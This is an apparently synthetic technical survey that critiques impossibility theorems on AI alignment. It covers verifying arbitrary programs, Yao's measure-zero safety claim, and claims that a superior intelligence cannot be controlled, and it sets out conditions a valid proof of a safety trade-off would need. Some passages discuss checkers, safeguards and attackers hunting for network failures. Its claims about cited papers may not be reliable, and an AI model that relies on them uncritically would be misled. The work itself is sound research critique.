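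Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open the safe. For any program $Q$, we could write a new program that runs $Q$ without letting it touch the safe, and opens the safe if $Q$ finishes. The new program leaves the safe closed exactly when $Q$ runs forever, so we could use the checker to determine whether $Q$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every $Q$, so the checker cannot exist.

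The theorem still allows proofs about specific programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print zero never opens the safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards.

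Melo and colleagues also point out that an ordinary feedforward network always finishes, so a checker could in principle try every input. This is manageable for a 32-bit input, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, but not for a colour photograph with 224 pixels on each side, which has about 1.2 million bits. A system that repeatedly calls such a network can lose the guarantee of finishing, but a fixed limit on the number of steps restores it. The kind of expressive power that matters for Rice's theorem is therefore the ability to compute without a time or memory limit, which a short program can have and a feedforward network lacks even with a trillion units.

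Pérez-Acle proves a more detailed result for programs with unlimited time and memory. A gatekeeper may read a program's code but can approve or reject it only with evidence that can be checked in finite time. For a rule such as "never open the safe", every violation eventually produces such evidence, but some programs that obey the rule never do. Any set of correct approval rules $n$ bits long fails to approve some permitted program of about $n$ bits. For the rule "always answer eventually", some compliant programs and some violations lack such evidence.

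If the rule covers only a program's first $T$ steps, a gatekeeper can always decide whether the program follows it, but for some programs the decision takes almost as long as running all $T$ steps. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are mostly programs designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle does not claim that real AI agents fail. A gatekeeper that is allowed to reject some safe programs can still avoid approving unsafe ones.

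*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion as Gumbau Mezquita, that no checker can approve all aligned systems, and only those, in polynomial time. Its first argument combines the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks with Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models with a fixed context length and finite numerical precision, so for them the argument depends on P ≠ NP.

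Agarwal's second argument is that a fast checker can test only finitely many inputs, while alignment concerns all of them. In the main example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it is aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs on every test input outside the small interval between those values. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not establish a separate obstacle for checkers that can read the system's parameters, because they can look up $\theta$.

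### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao presents five barriers to safe AI. For one of them, Yao argues that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume among all possible settings. If so, randomly chosen weights would be safe with probability zero.

Yao calls a network safe if every input is at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Yao's proof starts from safe weights and changes them in the direction that reduces this distance. If the distance was exactly $\varepsilon$, any such change makes the network unsafe. If it was $2\varepsilon$, a small enough step leaves the network safe because, as Yao states, the distance changes continuously with the weights. Yao writes that a step can still bring the distance below $\varepsilon$ in this case, but the proof requires an arbitrarily small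 step.

The proof has a second gap. Even if every safe setting had unsafe settings arbitrarily close to it, the safe settings could still fill almost all of the volume, just as the irrational numbers fill almost all of the real line.

The theorem itself is false. Suppose a pump delivers the dose $wx$ for readings $x$ between 0 and 1, and doses above 0.9 are harmful. If $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the pump is safe with probability 90 per cent. If we also require every reading to be at least 0.1 away from any that would produce a harmful dose, the probability is still about 82 per cent. In large networks, too, the safe weight settings occupy a positive volume. If a network's doses all stay below 0.8 on a bounded set of readings, any small enough change to its weights leaves every dose below 0.9.

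Positive volume can still be very small, and it does not guarantee that training will find a safe setting. Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but random sampling should have found no such policies if they had measure zero.

The measure-zero claim is more plausible when safety requires zero error. If the only safe value of $w$ is exactly 0.5, a random $w$ has zero probability of being safe. But allowing an error of 0.01 on either side makes an interval of length 0.02 acceptable. Yao tries to rule this out with a theorem that extends impossibility results from zero tolerance to any positive tolerance. The proof relies on the settings acceptable at a loose tolerance being a subset of those acceptable at a stricter one, but the reverse is true. Yao also assumes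 that the safety error changes continuously with the weights, so a single perfectly safe setting in the interior of the parameter space gives the acceptable settings positive volume at any positive tolerance.

Yao also calculates that only one in $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ bits is safe, or one in 65,536 for four bits. This assumes that exactly one function is safe, so each of the 16 possible four-bit inputs has only one safe answer. If safety depends on the answer to just one input, half of the functions are safe. Yao argues that training will almost never reach a safe setting, but takes it as an axiom that the safe set is too thin for a typical training path to hit.

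Yao's claim about checking has a sounder basis. Proving that a flexible enough system gives a safe answer to every input is as hard as proving that a logical formula is always true, which is coNP-complete and therefore probably impractical in the worst case. Yao adds that checking remains this hard at the small tolerances that high-stakes systems require, such as one failure in a billion, but the proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$ for inputs of $m$ bits. It therefore doesn't cover one failure in a billion when inputs have 30 bits or more.

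Random testing becomes useful if some rate of failure is acceptable. If at least 1 per cent of inputs cause failures, the chance that 688 random tests find none is less than 0.1 per cent, however large the network is. Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion with the same confidence takes about 6.9 billion tests. The tests must follow the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use, and someone has to recognise a failure when it occurs. The tests also give no protection against an attacker who searches for the remaining failures.

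## What a proof of the trade-off would have to show

The errors in Yao's paper do not rule out a better proof of a similar claim. Such a theorem would have the form

$$\rho_\delta(f) \;\ge\; g\big(P(f),\,\delta\big) \quad\text{for every network } f \text{ in a stated set } S.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the expressive power of a single trained function $f$, and $\rho_\delta(f)$ is its failure density, the share of inputs within $\delta$ of a failure point. The function $g$ gives the theorem's lower bound on this density.

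### Seven requirements

1. Idle units must not raise $P$, or padding provides a counterexample. Shmalo's count of distinct kinks passes this test. For example, a convolutional ReLU layer that applies $F$ filters at $S$ positions has at most $FS$ distinct kinks, whatever its weights. But a tiny ripple can add thousands of kinks without changing any label. A better measure for classifiers is the smallest number of units that could produce the same labels.
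2. The definition of failure must not refer to size or kinks. If every kink counts as a failure, networks with more kinks fail more by definition, and the theorem tells us nothing about danger.
3. The set $S$ must be explicit. "Every network" is false because of padding. "Every accurate network" is also false for many tasks. If some continuous function solves the task and its outputs all stay at least a distance $s$ from the harmful set, a large enough network stays within $s/2$ of that function and never fails. A theorem could still cover most networks under a stated distribution of weights, as Dirksen and colleagues do for steepness, or the networks that a stated training method finds, as Vardi and colleagues do.
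4. The bound must rise with expressive power, and it must not rise as $\delta$ shrinks, because every input within 0.001 of a failure is also within 0.01 of one. Yao's formula for large networks breaks the rule about $\delta$.
5. The inputs must be ones that can occur. A theorem about all possible images is mostly about static.
6. The theorem must apply at finite sizes. A limit as the number of units goes to infinity leaves open whether a trillion units is a large number. Shmalo's theorem applies to finite networks and datasets, but its constants have no stated values, so nobody can use it to calculate a bound for a real network.
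7. A further argument must lead from dense failures to loss of control.

A proof would also have to account for safeguards added to the network. If a network gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of inputs and a separate checker misses 1 per cent of those answers, only one input in 10,000 leads to harm. A classifier could also abstain unless it can prove that no change smaller than $\delta$ would alter its label. If almost every input were that close to a label change, the classifier would abstain almost every time and be useless, though still controlled. A machine can also fall back on a controller that is stable by design.

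The theorem therefore has to cover the whole system and show that every way of removing its failures also makes it useless. The drug pump, where one extra unit prevents every overdose, is a counterexample to Yao's argument that any checker would share the network's failures. Yao's argument is more plausible where harm is hard to recognise, as with a subtle error in medical advice. Even there, a proof would have to show that the checker fails on the same inputs as the network, or that an attacker can find inputs on which both fail.

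### Hidden assumptions in other impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 limits that bear on AI and marks which have proofs. It sorts the limits by cause: the limits of logical deduction, the limits of learning from finite experience, data that cannot distinguish between explanations, conflicts between goals, and excessive computation. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are of limited use because they are too specific or have implicit assumptions.

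One of Brcic and Yampolskiy's examples is Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot control a superior intelligence. It covers only explicit control, in which a machine carries out orders literally, and it relies on self-referential orders such as "Disobey this order," which no machine can carry out. They point out that the same proof also rules out controlling other people, and even oneself. We therefore learn little from it about AI in particular. Yao's formula has the same weakness, because it implies that a network with a constant output is almost entirely catastrophic.

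Other theorems in the survey are sound but narrower than they first appear. The good regulator theorem states that the simplest optimal controller must behave like a model of the system it controls, but a controller that is merely good enough need not. The no-free-lunch theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely, but real problems have structure that some algorithms exploit.

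Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety are possible but complete ones are not. The second claim is too broad for software, since the limit built into the pump's network provably holds for every input. However, that limit covers only the number the program computes, and a broken valve could still deliver the wrong dose.

### A proved trade-off in language generation

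The theory of language generation offers a better model for Yao's claim, since researchers there have proved a conflict between producing only valid strings and producing a wide range of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of languages $L_1, L_2, \dots$, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in $K$ eventually appears. After each string, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether an output was correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to $K$.

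Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that for many lists no algorithm can work out which language is $K$. Their algorithm keeps switching to smaller languages that fit the strings seen so far, so it may generate only a narrow part of $K$. As *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains, success in this game rules out endless hallucination (invalid output) but not mode collapse (output with too little variety).

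*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example in which the strings are integers. The list contains the set of all integers, $\mathbb{Z}$, and for each integer $i$ the language $L_i = \{i, i+1, i+2, \dots\}$. A generator can always produce valid output by choosing a number larger than any it has seen. But if it must name a whole set at each step, and from some point on that set must contain exactly the members of $K$ that the adversary has not revealed, then the adversary can defeat any generator.

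1. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if $K$ were $L_0$. At some point the generator must name only members of $L_0$, because otherwise it would fail if $K$ really were $L_0$.
2. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped, as if $K$ were $L_{-1}$. At some point the generator must name only members of $L_{-1}$.
3. The adversary does the same with −2, −3 and so on forever.

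The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$. But infinitely often, the generator has left out every integer below some point, so it never settles on the full set. Even a generator that is allowed to omit finitely many strings fails.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version for strings drawn at random from $K$. If no algorithm can identify $K$ in the limit, no generator in a broad class can be both valid and complete. The class includes every generator that produces text one token at a time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, constructed a list for which no generator of any kind can be both valid and complete. Kalavasis and colleagues then removed the restriction on generators, showing that complete and valid generation is possible exactly when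 identification is.

Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible only if each language on the list has a finite subset that no smaller language on the list contains. In the example, $\mathbb{Z}$ has no such subset, because any finite set of integers fits inside some $L_i$.

The theorem does not apply to finite lists, since every finite list allows identification, or to generators that receive negative examples, meaning strings labelled as outside $K$. With both positive and negative examples, valid and complete generation is possible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback after a language model's initial training can serve as negative examples.

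A weaker definition of breadth removes much of the conflict. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, count all the strings that a generator ever outputs and measure their share of the first $N$ strings of $K$ as $N$ grows. They proved that a valid generator can always cover at least half of $K$ by this measure. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings first. In the integer example, a generator can make some wrong guesses and still become valid. Each time the adversary reveals a new lowest number, the generator can try a few numbers below it. If $K$ is some $L_i$, new lowest numbers stop appearing, so the wrong guesses stop too.

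Good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for some lists, every valid generator leaves arbitrarily large regions of $K$ almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) works out the best guarantee against such gaps when the strings lie along a line, which can be any value from 0 to ½ depending on the list. If the strings are points in two or more dimensions, like the embeddings that language models use, the best generator for one language may have to do worse on another.

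Allowing a generator to make mistakes does not always raise the coverage it can guarantee. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found an uncountable collection of languages for which a valid generator exists but guaranteed coverage is zero, however often the generator is allowed to make mistakes.

The theorem on complete generation meets most of the requirements. A failure is a string outside $K$, and the adversary fixes $K$ before the generator starts. Idle units are irrelevant because the theorem allows unlimited computation. It covers every algorithm and states exactly which lists cause the conflict. But it concerns behavior in the limit, so it doesn't establish what happens after a million examples. It also leaves the designer in control, since the designer can always make a generator valid by giving up breadth. The conflict comes from missing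 information, and adding parameters to the generator would neither cause nor cure it. The theorem is a good example of how to prove a trade-off, but it isn't evidence for Yao's trade-off.

### The main theorems compared

The table compares the main theorems with the first six requirements. "Instability" means whatever each theorem bounds, such as steepness, closeness to a label change or invalid output.

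| Theorem | Idle units can inflate the measure | Failure defined without size | Holds for | Guaranteed instability as networks grow | Inputs | Finite sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | Yes | No | Every network (false) | Rises | All points in a region | No |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Yes | Yes | Networks with bounded weights that fit noise | Falls | Spheres, Gaussians and similar | Up to constants |
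| Shmalo | No | Yes | Two-layer networks that fit noise | Falls | Sphere or Gaussian | Up to constants |
| von Berg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Classifiers from a finite set that fit noise | Falls | Spheres, Gaussians and similar | Up to constants |
| Vardi and colleagues | No size measure | Yes | Two-layer networks that training approaches | Same at every width | Nearly orthogonal points | Up to constants |
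| Di Lillo | No | Yes | Random networks, on average | Rises or falls with depth | Sphere | Infinite width only |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | No size measure | Yes | A broad class of generators | Independent of size | Random strings from $K$ | No |

Some laws of robustness depend on parameter count, but padding a network with idle units does not refute them. Their bounds fall as networks grow, so idle units only make the bounds weaker. The laws are also becoming more general. More and colleagues report that Das and co-workers have extended them to common classification losses, and von Berg and colleagues note that their own version applies to classifiers with discontinuous outputs.

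None of these theorems proves that dense failures lead to loss of control. Apart from Yao's, only Di Lillo's results allow instability to rise with size. Suppose the outputs of these random networks have variance 1, and the sign of the output is the label. The mean squared slope is $r^L$ for $L$ layers, and a formula that Stephen Rice published in the 1940s then gives the expected number of label changes per unit of distance:

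$$\frac{r^{L/2}}{\pi}.$$

With $r = 1.5$, this is about 2.4 for ten layers and 18 for twenty. The share of inputs within $\delta$ of a label change therefore tends to rise with depth and falls as $\delta$ shrinks, as a valid trade-off requires. But these networks are untrained and infinitely wide, and a label change is not necessarily an error. When $r$ is below 1, extra layers make label changes rarer.

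### Conjectures that remain open

A precise conjecture can be useful well before it is proved. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) specified the data, the networks and the rate at which steepness must depend on width. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, their conjecture implies that a two-layer network can fit random labels with about 16 units but needs roughly 50,000 to fit them smoothly. They proved it for cases where the number of examples is close to the number of input dimensions. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) covered networks with bounded weights, and Shmalo covered piecewise-linear activations with any weights, up to a logarithmic factor. For other activations with unrestricted weights, the conjecture remains largely open beyond very narrow networks.

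Yao's claim could be made equally precise for trained networks. The inputs could be points on the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii of 1 and 1.3, where the correct label is the sphere a point lies on. The $n$ training points are chosen at random, and each gets the wrong label with probability 10 per cent. A ReLU network is then trained by gradient descent from random weights until it fits every label. A failure is a point on either sphere that the network mislabels, and $\delta$ is 0.1, too small for an attacker to move a point from one sphere to the other.

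**Conjecture 1: wider networks fail more densely.** Let $f_m$ be a trained network with two hidden layers of $m$ units. Whenever $m \ge n$ and $m' \ge 2m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\rho_{0.1}(f_{m'}) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\,\rho_{0.1}(f_m).$$

Padding does not refute the conjecture, because gradient descent from random weights does not normally leave the extra units idle. The mislabelled training points are failures at every width, so the conjecture requires additional failures to appear as the network widens. One pair of widths where the average density stays the same or falls would refute it. Testing it would require finding the errors exactly, which verification methods can do for small networks. The conjecture is probably false, because the margins that von Berg and colleagues measured mostly grew with width.

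**Conjecture 2: deeper networks fail more densely if they start out steep.** The networks have a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, a fixed width, and initial weights for which $r$ is greater than 1. Among the depths at which training fits every label, the average failure density rises with depth.

Di Lillo's results make this conjecture plausible before training, but training could reverse the trend. Raghu and colleagues found that training shortened the curves traced by networks with large initial weights. The conjecture would be false if, for any two depths, the deeper network had the same or a lower average density. Even if it is true, engineers could try to avoid the problem by choosing initial weights with $r$ below 1.

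**Conjecture 3: training wastes extra width.** Give $n$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions purely random labels, 1 or −1, with $n$ at least $d$. There is a constant $c > 0$ such that a two-layer ReLU network of any width, trained by gradient descent to fit all the labels, will with high probability have a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}.$$

When $d$ is large enough to keep the points well apart, a network with $2n$ units can fit these labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5, however large $n/d$ is. The conjecture is that gradient descent does not find such a network. Shmalo's experiment with eight examples per dimension is consistent with this, since extra width barely reduced the steepest slope. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to prove that the slopes of trained networks stay bounded as $n/d$ grows. Experiments with 80 or 800 examples per dimension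 could indicate whether such a proof is likely to exist. The conjecture is weaker than Yao's claim that extra units do harm, because it implies only that they fail to help.
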